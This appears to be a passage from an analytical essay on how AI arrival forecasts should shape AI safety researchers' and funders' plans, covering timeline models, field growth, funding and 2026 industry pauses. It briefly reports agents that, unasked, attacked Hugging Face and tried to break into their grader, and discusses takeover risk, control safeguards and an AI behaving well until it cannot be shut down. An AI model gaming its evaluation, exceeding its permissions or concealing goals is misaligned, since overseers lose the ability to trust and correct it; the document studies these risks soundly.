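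Taylor's notes on the first row explain part of the pattern. She guessed that in the 2027 scenario America has an 85% chance of gaining a lead that nobody can challenge, and that if it does, there is a 22% chance that a small group seizes power. By 2045 those figures fall to 35% and 7%. But China's chance of such a lead rises from 10% to 50%, and she thought an extreme concentration of power about 50% likely in that case. The risk from an American coup therefore falls from about 19 percentage points to 2, while the risk from a Chinese lead rises from 5 to 25. In the middle scenario the two risks add up to slightly less than in the earliest or latest one. These are guesses about the politics of two countries up to twenty years ahead, and the later rows, which affect the ratios more, are even less well supported.

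### A researcher who can do more in 2027

Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario and by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. On Taylor's estimates, the researcher would have 1.5/1.29 = 1.16 times as much leverage in 2027 as in 2035. On MacAskill's estimates, the ratio is 1.5/1.54 = 0.97, so the researcher would have slightly more leverage in 2035.

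Because the numbers are this close, her choice depends on how likely she thinks each date is. If she thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, she should prepare for 2035 on either author's estimates. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely, she should prepare for 2027, because her work would then do about twice as much good in expectation.

The factor of 1.5 may be too low for someone like her. On the logarithmic assumption, her effect on the risk depends on her share of the field's total work. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If the safety field grows at that rate for the eight years between the two scenarios, it becomes 2.1 to 6 times as large. If her output stays the same, her share shrinks by that factor, so she would cut the risk 2.1 to 6 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. That favours 2027 on both authors' estimates. A fund that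 grows as fast as the field keeps its share, so its manager cuts the risk by the same amount in either case and should prefer 2035, when the future is worth more.

MacAskill and Taylor gave similar advice for different reasons. They thought work to prevent AI takeover has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years off. They advised experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once to lean towards the early end of that range. They advised funders to lean towards 2035, because few people could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, when people who know the subject would be scarce. A later date would probably also give funders longer to buy AI labour while people can still control it.

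They advised people who want to improve a future without takeover to plan for AI arriving in ten years or more. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 60% in an early scenario and 80% in a late one, the same improvement is worth a third more in the late one. They could not tell whether improvements would be easier or harder to make by then. People will understand the problems better, but the safety community now has close ties to the leading American companies, and it would have much less access if a government project or a Chinese company were leading instead.

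Some of their other considerations also point towards early dates. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack this advantage. A long wait also has dangers, because every year before AI can prevent war or engineered pandemics carries some risk of them.

The two authors put little weight on the numbers. They began the exercise expecting the future to be worth more the later AI arrived, and finished it much less sure. They said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have given the early scenario the highest value. Their lasting contribution is the extra factor in the formula. A ratio between 1.3 and 1.9 is also small compared with the several-fold differences between serious forecasters' probabilities of AI arriving in the next two years.

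### Ord's case for a spread of plans

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should stop choosing between early and late forecasts. Well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone confident of a narrow range of dates must think that nearly all the others are wrong. Most forecasters also give wide ranges themselves. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, thought that AI as good as the top experts at nearly everything would most likely arrive in 2028. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Ord's own range is wider, with a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

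Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms. The chance of arrival was 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

He warned governments against two mistakes in handling this uncertainty. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before. The other is to wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until AI is about to arrive, when only crude measures will be left.

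If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the world will have changed in ways that matter for today's plans. Ord suggested that other companies might lead after a financial crash, that China might make its own advanced chips, partly in response to American export controls, and that unemployment caused by AI might have made strict regulation popular. He therefore thought people planning for late dates should spend less time on the companies and politicians now in charge, be less willing to compromise their values to please them, and avoid saying things that would discredit them if several more years pass without a transformation.

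The late dates also give slow projects time to have an effect. Ord thought that a book takes about five years to have one, including the writing, the publisher's delays and a year or more for people to read it. He saw a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would have without a deadline. He once put off writing another book because he thought time was too short, but he now considers that reasoning much weaker than it seemed. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it stays the best about half the time after allowing for the arrival date, because people's best options are often several times better than their second best.

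Ord agreed that governments and universities should do more to prepare for early AI. He was less sure about people who already work on AI risk, because he thought they might have gone beyond hedging against early AI and begun to bet on it. One reader disagreed, saying that much of the research on problems other than AI takeover could not be finished if AI came soon, and that the researchers rarely ask who would solve those problems then.

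Some kinds of work suit particular dates whatever the forecast. The table combines suggestions from Forethought, Delaney and Ord.

| Kind of work | Arrival dates at which it does most good |
|---|---|
| Policy inside AI companies | Very early |
| Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques | Early |
| American government policy | All |
| Policy in middle-sized countries and in China | Middle and late |
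| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or later |
| Support for candidates for junior political offices | 2035 or later |
| New research fields, organisations and books | More than about five years away |

A community can prepare for the whole range of possible arrival dates even though no individual can. Delaney thought that people in leading AI companies and important government posts should specialise in very early dates and secondary-school pupils in later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast.

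### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on early arrival dates. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thought work aimed at early dates had more leverage, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, the world would resemble today's, and the risk would be greater. He added that people think more practically about something that might happen soon.

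His most distinctive reason was that work aimed at early dates is still useful if AI arrives late, while work aimed at late dates is of less use if it arrives early. This can settle the choice even when early arrival is less likely. Let p be the chance that AI arrives early. If it arrives late, work aimed at the early date keeps a fraction s of the value that work aimed at the late date would have had. If it arrives early, work aimed at the late date keeps a fraction t. With equal leverage at both dates, it is better to aim early when:

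p + (1 − p) × s > p × t + (1 − p)

This simplifies to p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × (1 − s). If s is 60% and t is 20%, aiming early is better when p, the chance of early arrival, is above one third. If s and t are equal, p has to be above one half.

Nobody has measured s or t. MacAskill and Taylor partly support Greenblatt because they expect research aimed at early dates to build a community that can turn to other problems. They also say that some work for late dates has to begin now and that transfer cannot replace it. If 2035 looks as Ord describes, s may be lower for political work, because contacts in today's companies and government may be worth little by then. Safety techniques could keep their value better or worse than those contacts, depending on how much AI systems change.

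Another reader objected that work aimed at early dates can do harm, because AI companies use the expectation of early AI to justify building it themselves. Greenblatt had allowed that such work could do some harm if AI arrives late, but thought the harm was usually small. He took most seriously the objection behind Forethought's advice on trajectory impact. If improving the future matters more than preventing a takeover, and people can do more to improve it when AI arrives late, most effort should be aimed at late dates. He doubted both conditions but was very unsure.

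### How the level of risk changes the answer

Greenblatt noted that his claim about riskier dates depends on how high the risk is. Delaney separates two arguments that people use. In "firefighting", someone who thinks the overall risk is low prepares for AI to arrive unusually early, because she expects most of the risk to lie in those cases. In "playing to your outs", a card player's phrase for relying on the few cards that could still win the game, someone who thinks the overall risk is very high prepares for late dates, because humanity has a good chance only in those cases.

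Both follow from an S-shaped curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's model, where effort achieves the most when the outcome is uncertain. The table uses invented figures for an optimist and a pessimist, and assumes that the same effort would double the odds of avoiding a takeover at either date.

| | Chance of avoiding a takeover, early date | Chance of avoiding a takeover, late date | Gain from the effort, early date | Gain from the effort, late date |
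|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 65% | 95% | 14 points | 2 points |
| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | 5 points | 17 points |

If an optimist and a pessimist both think early and late arrival are equally likely, the optimist should plan for early arrival and the pessimist for late arrival, even though both believe early arrival is more dangerous.

Delaney's other reasons to plan for early dates are that they are neglected, that the near future is easier to predict, and that it is easier to switch from early plans to late ones than the reverse. His reasons to plan for late dates are that junior people could become influential, that some projects have steps that must be done in sequence, that a future American government may be more open to regulation, and that careful preparation might allow better futures. He thought the reasons for early dates were slightly stronger, and suggested planning for the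 date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived under a given forecast. Under Ord's forecast, that is about 2033.

Option value is weaker for work that compounds. Someone who spends 2027 on urgent research and then recruits for 2035 loses one of nine years of recruiting. If recruiting would have made her movement 20% larger each year, the movement ends up about 17% smaller than if she had recruited from the start.

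### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026, some of the best-known forecasters sharply raised their probability of very early arrival dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) attributes this mainly to a report that METR published on 5 November, after four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The researchers concluded that AI progress at the company, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI itself.

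Five days later, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, under even its most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4%. The group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and its extrapolations range from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

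The definitions in the table matter as much as the dates.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | 20% within five years, median 2038 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | 25% within two and a half years, 50% within five |
| Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
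| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last three rows are conditional forecasts. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, so its figures are higher than the overall chance of arrival. If there is a 30% chance that companies or governments slow progress enough to rule out 2027, a 50% forecast for that year becomes an overall chance of 35%.

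The METR report is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence before publication, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic of very rapid progress complained that too much was missing, and Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Most people who worry about such risks still think the worst dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months. Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, is among the more alarmed. In a series of lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster progress within a year or two.

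In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% if nobody slows development, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, and equally bad if it relies on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback.

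Forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the report. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI, on roughly comparable definitions, from 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020, 2027 in December 2022, and back to 2030 by early 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year period. Someone who rebuilt her plans around each new forecast would have changed direction repeatedly, which is a practical reason to prefer work that would be useful whether AGI arrives early or late.

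Ord's position has changed less. In an interview with Wiblin, he kept his median of 2038 but said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

### What to do if a date passes

When a year passes without transformative AI, the probability that a forecast had assigned to that year is spread over later years. How much this should change a plan depends on how the forecast distributes probability across years.

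If someone considers only two arrival dates, 2027 and 2035, her plans should change abruptly if 2027 passes without an arrival. All the probability then moves to 2035, so she should drop anything that was useful only for the early date. She would also have eight years, enough to build a new organisation or research field, whereas a year earlier she could not have been sure of having two.

If the hazard of arrival is constant, a funder whose median is twelve years away today will still have a median twelve years away in 2036, provided arrival hasn't happened by then. The dates in his plan keep moving later, and he never learns that it is time to change the plan.

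A log-normal curve lies between these. One with a median of twelve years and a 20% chance of arrival within five also gives a 9% chance within three, so it matches the early part of Ord's forecast well. The table shows how the median remaining wait changes as years pass without AI.

| Years already passed | Remaining wait, constant hazard | Remaining wait, log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 years | 12 years |
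| 5 | 12 years | 10.6 years |
| 10 | 12 years | 11.7 years |
| 20 | 12 years | 14.4 years |

The hazard rate on this curve rises to about 7% a year around the seventh year and then declines slowly. Someone who trusts the curve should therefore do more direct work over the first several years, then gradually return to building capacity if AI still has not arrived. Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast follows a similar pattern. If the current presidential term ends without AI, his probability that it arrives in the next term rises from 35% to 49%. If that term also passes without AI, his probability for the following term is only 35%.

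The curve has faults at both ends. It gives only a 0.4% chance of arrival within nine months, which looks too low after the evidence of November 2026. Its long tail is also thinner than Ord's. With Ord's tail, the remaining wait would eventually grow faster than the table suggests.

The fact that transformative AI has not arrived yet is only one kind of evidence about when it will, and on its own it can only move a forecast later. Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier between 2018 and 2022, even though transformative AI did not arrive in that time, because he also considered what AI systems could do. The reason a date passes matters too. If 2027 passes because AI systems stopped improving, the researcher with two scenarios is right to shift to planning for 2035. If it passes because the companies paused just short of a Superhuman AI Researcher, transformative AI could arrive soon after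 the pause ends, and she should keep preparing for early dates.

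## How fast capacity grows and how quickly work goes out of date

Forecasts of AI's arrival supply only the hazard rate h. Whether to build capacity first also depends on the growth rate g and, when people have some idea of the date, the depreciation rate d. Most of the models use guesses for g and d.

In the small model, the break-even median equals the time capacity takes to double, so the table gives a doubling time for each growth rate. The assumed rates for money and capacity come from Cook and Corlouer, and the past growth rate of the effective altruism community comes from Forethought.

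| What grows | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| Money, as assumed in 2022 | 20%, falling to 8.5% | 3.5, rising to 8 |
| Skills, people and trust, as assumed in 2022 | 40%, falling to 20% | 1.7, rising to 3.5 |
| Effective altruism community, past growth | 10–25% | 7 to 3 |
| Staff of all AI safety organisations, 2022–2025 | 40% | 2 |
| Their technical staff only, 2022–2025 | 26% | 3 |
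| Effective altruist fortunes without Bankman-Fried's, 2015–2022 | 6% | 12 |

Someone who trusts the 40% figure for staff should build first if her median is more than two years away.

### Counting the people

According to two counts, about 300 people worked full time on technical safety research in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number working full time on governance, policy and advocacy rose from about 100 to about 500 over the same period.

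The fivefold rise in governance staff is doubtful. Governance organisations that already existed in 2022 had about 290 staff in 2025, nearly three times the 2022 count for the whole area. They may have grown that much, but the later list probably also included institutions that the earlier one left out. The technical figures are more consistent, since organisations that existed in 2022 had about 380 technical staff in 2025, against 300 in the earlier count. For the small model, 26% is therefore a safer growth rate than 40%.

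Both counts miss many people. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, but the 2025 list has 10. University researchers who do safety work under another name don't appear in either count. The 2025 list has 195 technical safety staff across seven well-known employers, including Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Apply to MATS 9.0* claims that over 200 alumni of MATS, a twelve-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, work at those employers and others like them. Olson (2026) roughly estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That could mean 300 people, but the 2025 list has 105 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. These gaps affect the growth rate, g, only if the share of people missed changed between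 the two counts.

A bigger problem is that headcount is a poor measure of capacity. Cook and Corlouer measure research in "quality-adjusted relevant effort units", in which an expert's hour counts for more than a novice's and obsolete research counts for nothing. Suppose the 300 technical staff who joined between 2022 and 2025 were each worth half an experienced colleague. Capacity would then have grown by half instead of doubling, so g would be about 14% and the break-even median would be five years instead of three.

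Output is no better as a measure. According to a comment on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the number of papers and forum posts about alignment rose from under 20 a year in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, or more than 80% a year. But forum posts grew much faster than papers, and they range from theorems to informal notes written in an afternoon.

### How long a recruit takes to become useful

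*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on after the main programme. About five months after they finished, 61% were working full time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. Three quarters had published something, counting forum posts and code. Fellows who stay on are probably stronger than average.

A broader survey, MATS (2026), suggests a slightly longer delay. It covers 106 alumni who answered in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 33 from the two newest groups, 36% had published since the programme, compared with 77% of the 73 from earlier groups. New groups started about five months apart, so most fellows who publish seem to do so within about a year. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the true delay may be longer. The survey's employment figures are hard to use because they place 95% of respondents at AI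 safety organisations and 81% at leading AI companies.

Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 11% took another fellowship afterwards because they either needed more training or had not found a job.

Publishing a paper is a low bar, however. Growth compounds only when recruits can train others, and MATS needs about 100 mentors for every 120 fellows. Suppose each mentor trains 1.2 fellows a year, and half of the fellows become mentors themselves L years later. This year's new mentors then come from the fellows of L years ago, when there were fewer mentors to train them. If the number of mentors grows steadily at rate g, it was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gL), so:

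g = 1.2 × 0.5 × e^(−gL)

If fellows can mentor after one year, g is 40%. If they need three years, it is 27%, and if they need five, 21%. The half is invented, but with any other value growth would still be slower the longer fellows take to become mentors. Cook and Corlouer's initial 40% is plausible only if recruits can teach almost as soon as they have learned. Their later 20% is closer to what we would expect if mentoring takes years of experience.

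### How much of the growth the programmes cause

A graduate of a training programme adds to the field's capacity only if she would not have joined the field otherwise and nobody equally good would have taken her job. The evidence on both points is very weak. By 2026, none of 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who did not take part. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results.

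*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* relies on what alumni think would have happened without the programme, and fewer than half of the alumni approached replied. Of those who answered, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise, and 10% said MATS had sped it up by more than six months. But 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that they were determined enough to find another way into the field. Many rejected applicants are determined too, since 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026).

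MATS reports that when alumni named what they had gained, 32 chose research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from a mentor. Skill adds to what the field can do. A stronger CV may only decide which of two applicants gets a job, though it also makes it somewhat easier for employers to find good people.

MATS describes its main aim as getting talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. When it speeds up people who would have joined anyway, counting its graduates greatly overstates its effect. If AI is five years away, a recruit who would otherwise never have joined adds five years of work, while one who joins six months early adds half a year.

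These corrections multiply. If half of a programme's graduates would have joined anyway, and half of the rest took jobs that equally good people would have filled, only a quarter of the apparent growth is real. If the field's 40% growth came entirely from such programmes, the true g would be 10%, and the break-even median would rise from two years to seven. Someone with a median of five years would then switch from building capacity first to working directly.

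Some graduates may do harm. About 4.5% of the alumni of the nine fellowships were working at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams. If they speed up AI, the programmes raise h as well as g.

A better test would take little extra work, because programmes already rank their applicants and could compare the careers of people just above and just below the cutoff. MATS ranks its applicants, makes about 120 offers and puts others on a waiting list, so the comparison group already exists. A single cohort would be too small to show a modest effect, so several programmes would have to combine their data. An organiser at another programme objected that the top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve together, and that such a test would not measure the effect on them. But outstanding applicants are the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may change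 their careers least.

### What became of the money

The measured growth of money depends on a handful of people. Cook and Corlouer cited an estimate that the effective altruism movement had about $46 billion at the end of 2021, and that this had grown 37% a year since 2015. After Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared in November 2022, $15.3 billion was left, less than half of their own later total. The movement had lost two thirds of its money in about a year, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, owned more than half of what remained. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of the money was for AI risk, so the fund in their model should have been about $2.3 billion instead of $4 billion.

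Their plausible range for the growth rate in 2022 was 5% to 40%. That range doesn't allow for losing half the money in a few weeks, and a smooth growth rate poorly describes wealth that arrives and leaves with single donors. They acknowledged this and experimented with letting new funders arrive over time, but doubted it would change their advice much.

The next large fortunes will probably belong to people who own shares in AI companies. Forethought expects that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the safety community will be fairly rich from such investments. In spring 2026, a prediction market gave an 84% chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public by the end of March 2027. Staff could then donate their shares much more easily, though most have no obligation to give the money away, let alone to AI safety.

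This wealth also depends on when AI arrives. Forethought thinks that if AI takes longer, today's leading companies are more likely to have lost their value in a crash or been overtaken. Donors who hold shares in them would then be richest if AI comes soon, when there is least time to use the money, and might be much poorer if it comes late.

A funder who already has money to give has a reason to spend it sooner if other donors are about to have much more. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic assumption, if other donors triple total funding, each dollar the funder has saved buys a third as much as it would have before. The funder's own investments would have to triple over the same period to make up for this. So large gains by other donors do not raise the funder's g, and may lower it.

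### Whether people or money is scarcer

The field has enough beginners. About 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If the field grows by 40% from its 2025 size of 1,100 full-time jobs, it will add about 440, enough for roughly one fellow in five. Most fellows therefore can't expect a newly created job, though some will replace people who leave and others already have jobs or degrees to return to.

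Experienced people are scarcer. Organisations want both research managers and researchers who can work without supervision, and they struggle to find heads of operations who know the field. The difficulty may be partly in how people enter it. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, received over 700 applications for its first group. The organisers turned away some top candidates for lack of places, according to Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop Applications*. But employers also want years of context in the field, which three days cannot give an accountant or a manager.

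Grantmakers are scarce too. Between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, and they leave promising projects unfunded because they lack time to assess them. If each handles about $10 million a year, spending an extra $2 billion a year at that rate would require 200 more grantmakers. Some teams are growing fast. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled.

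Money is still short in places. AI Safety Camp, one of the oldest training programmes, runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety, but it won't fund whole categories of projects, so a good project in one of those categories may have no other funder to approach.

Based on these measurements, g therefore differs between the senior researcher and the funder. A researcher who can supervise newcomers supplies what the field lacks, and her effort probably grows faster than the field's average. An extra beginner who has to wait for a mentor contributes less than the average suggests. The funder's return is still what his investments earn, unless he can pay experienced people to teach, manage or assess grants.

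### How long work stays useful

Depreciation is harder to measure than growth. Cook guessed in 2022 that if AGI does not come until 2050, between 1% and 30% of current research on large language models will still be useful then. The write-up spreads this loss over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, his guess implies that research loses between 4% and 16% of its value a year. He chose 3%, which is below that range and would leave 43% of the research useful in 2050. He may have wanted a lower figure because the model's research stock also includes trained researchers, but the results for late arrival dates then depend on skills staying useful much longer than findings.

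He was much less certain about influence. His estimates of its decay rate range from 15% to 300% a year, so half of any influence might be gone after four and a half years or after less than three months.

Some methods have lasted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model on their preferences, dates from 2017, and developers were still using versions of it in 2025. Work of that age would keep 79% of its value if it went out of date at 3% a year, and 14% at 25% a year. But this one example is a biased sample, because people forget the methods that nobody uses. A method can also stay in use without making AI safer, and researchers disagree about whether this one has helped.

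The field's changing interests also suggest how quickly work goes out of date. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose. In 2024 it ended its technical programme and turned to advocacy. In the 2025 count, eight people still worked on agent foundations at other organisations, while about 200 worked on language-model safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The older work may still prove useful despite being out of fashion. If it does not, a researcher who trained for it in 2015 has had to learn a new field.

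Organisations themselves seem to last longer. Of the 70 technical organisations and research groups on the 2025 list, three had closed, or about one closure for every hundred years of combined operation. The true rate is surely higher, because a list compiled in 2025 would easily miss groups that closed years earlier.

A higher depreciation rate for research strengthens the case for waiting only if people know roughly when AI will arrive. The number of technical staff doubled in three years. At that growth rate, if the arrival date is known, waiting three years multiplies the value of the work by 2.2 when research loses 3% of its value a year and by 3.3 when it loses 16%. If instead the chance of arrival stays constant from year to year, with a median arrival five years away, the multiplier is 1.3 at either rate.

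Depreciation of the capacity itself always counts against building, because it is subtracted directly from the growth rate g. Suppose a group gets to know people at AI companies, and new contacts would increase its influence by 30% a year. If a quarter of its influence also disappears each year, as Cook assumed, its influence grows by only 5% a year. The break-even median then rises from about two years to fourteen, so influence is a poor thing to build up unless AI is a long way off.

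## Other funders' responses and the possibility of delaying AI

Most of the models described so far assume that funders and researchers can't affect how much safety work other people do or when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer considered the omission of outsiders' work their model's biggest weakness and suggested rough fixes. A funder could raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem first, or assume that the research will happen anyway and that the funding only makes it happen sooner. Neither fix covers the case in which the funder's spending leads other people to do less.

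### Safety work that replaces other people's

AI companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety research, since unsafe products damage their brands and lead to lawsuits and regulation. A company will keep paying until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than a dollar spent on making its systems more capable. If a foundation pays for research that the company wanted anyway, the company can spend less on it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million on tests that stop chatbots from giving harmful answers, and the companies cut their own spending on such tests by $8 million. The foundation has bought $2 million of extra testing, and the companies have $8 million more for other things, probably including faster development.

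Fear can have the same effect. Accidents and other warning signs worry companies, governments and the public, who then put more effort into safety. As the warning signs become rarer, people relax and the effort falls, until it settles at whatever level seems adequate for the warnings they see. If this equilibrium argument is right, early work that removes warning signs mostly replaces effort that others would have made later. It could even do harm by preventing a frightening but limited accident that would have led to a treaty.

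The level that seems adequate may be far too low, because nobody responds to the kind of danger Alexander described, in which an AI system behaves well until people can no longer shut it down.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Nobody had asked them to do either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow AI down, which is the kind of reaction one would expect under the equilibrium argument.

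Displacement also affects the small model. If other people would have done a share of today's direct work anyway, only the rest counts, and the same is true of later work:

multiplier from waiting = e^((g−h)T) × (share of later work that is extra) / (share of today's work that is extra)

With a median timeline of five years, keeping money in the stock market for three years before spending it multiplies its value by 0.77. The multiplier rises to 1.53 if half of the work funded today would have happened anyway and none of the later work would have. But if companies become more worried as AI gets closer, they will probably do more of the later work themselves, which favours acting now.

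### Work that escapes the problem

Work avoids this problem if companies have little commercial reason to do it and it doesn't hide warning signs. One example is ambitious research on keeping far more capable systems safe, because it does little to improve the behaviour of today's systems. Another is research on how countries could check that others are obeying a treaty. Campaigning for regulation may provoke companies into more lobbying, but that costs them money. An organisation with a plan ready before an accident could also have a lot of influence after it.

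The argument has a stranger implication for AI control, which means safeguards that prevent harm even if an AI system has bad goals. While AI is too weak to take over the world, strong safeguards would hide useful warnings. Once AI could take over without them, companies would need them immediately. This implies that researchers should develop the safeguards now and companies should install them later. But nobody knows when AI will become that capable or how long installation will take. Installing the safeguards a month late could allow an AI takeover, which would be far worse than losing some warnings by installing them a year early.

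Work can still be useful when it replaces what others would have done. A company's staff may raise a safety score without making anything safer, and someone who cares about preventing catastrophe may do the same job better.

### Early work that draws others in

Cotton-Barratt's model in which work leads to more work assumes the opposite response. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how this can happen between companies. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says that after a few such messages, those employers become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

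Events in late 2026 are consistent with his account. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps to the whole industry, and by early December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. But this all came after the Hugging Face attack, which could have led to the same commitments without Anthropic's example.

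A company can invite evaluators in only if somebody has already trained them. METR had staff who could spend eleven weeks examining Anthropic's progress because people had built the organisation years earlier. Building this capacity early makes a later burst of concern more useful. Wei Dai also expected that money would be plentiful later and qualified people scarce, which is another reason to build it.

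Drawing others in can also speed up AI. Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better when a company leads, and that leading accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which he thinks are still woefully inadequate.

### Commitments and pauses in 2026

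By the summer, employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down.

In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower progress without a halt. He believed that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that time as better operations, alignment research, interpretability and testing. By the same reasoning as Ord's nearsightedness argument, he thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about dangerous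 AI from the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The company said in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and it asked for shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It had nevertheless released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November.

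Anthropic announced on the same day that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no particular incident had prompted it, and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was disappointing. Smaller experiments continue, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that they will make up for part of the lost time.

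The delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If Anthropic now makes a year's progress in six months, as METR's estimate implies for well-specified tests, a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the six months saved.

Anthropic has mostly committed people and time. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. In the 2025 count of the field, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together had only 105 safety staff. Some of the transferred engineers will do ordinary computer security, but Anthropic has probably added about as many people to safety work in a few months as all the independent safety organisations hire in a year.

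Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve future ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once AI starts to improve itself fully. Six waiting periods would total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model.

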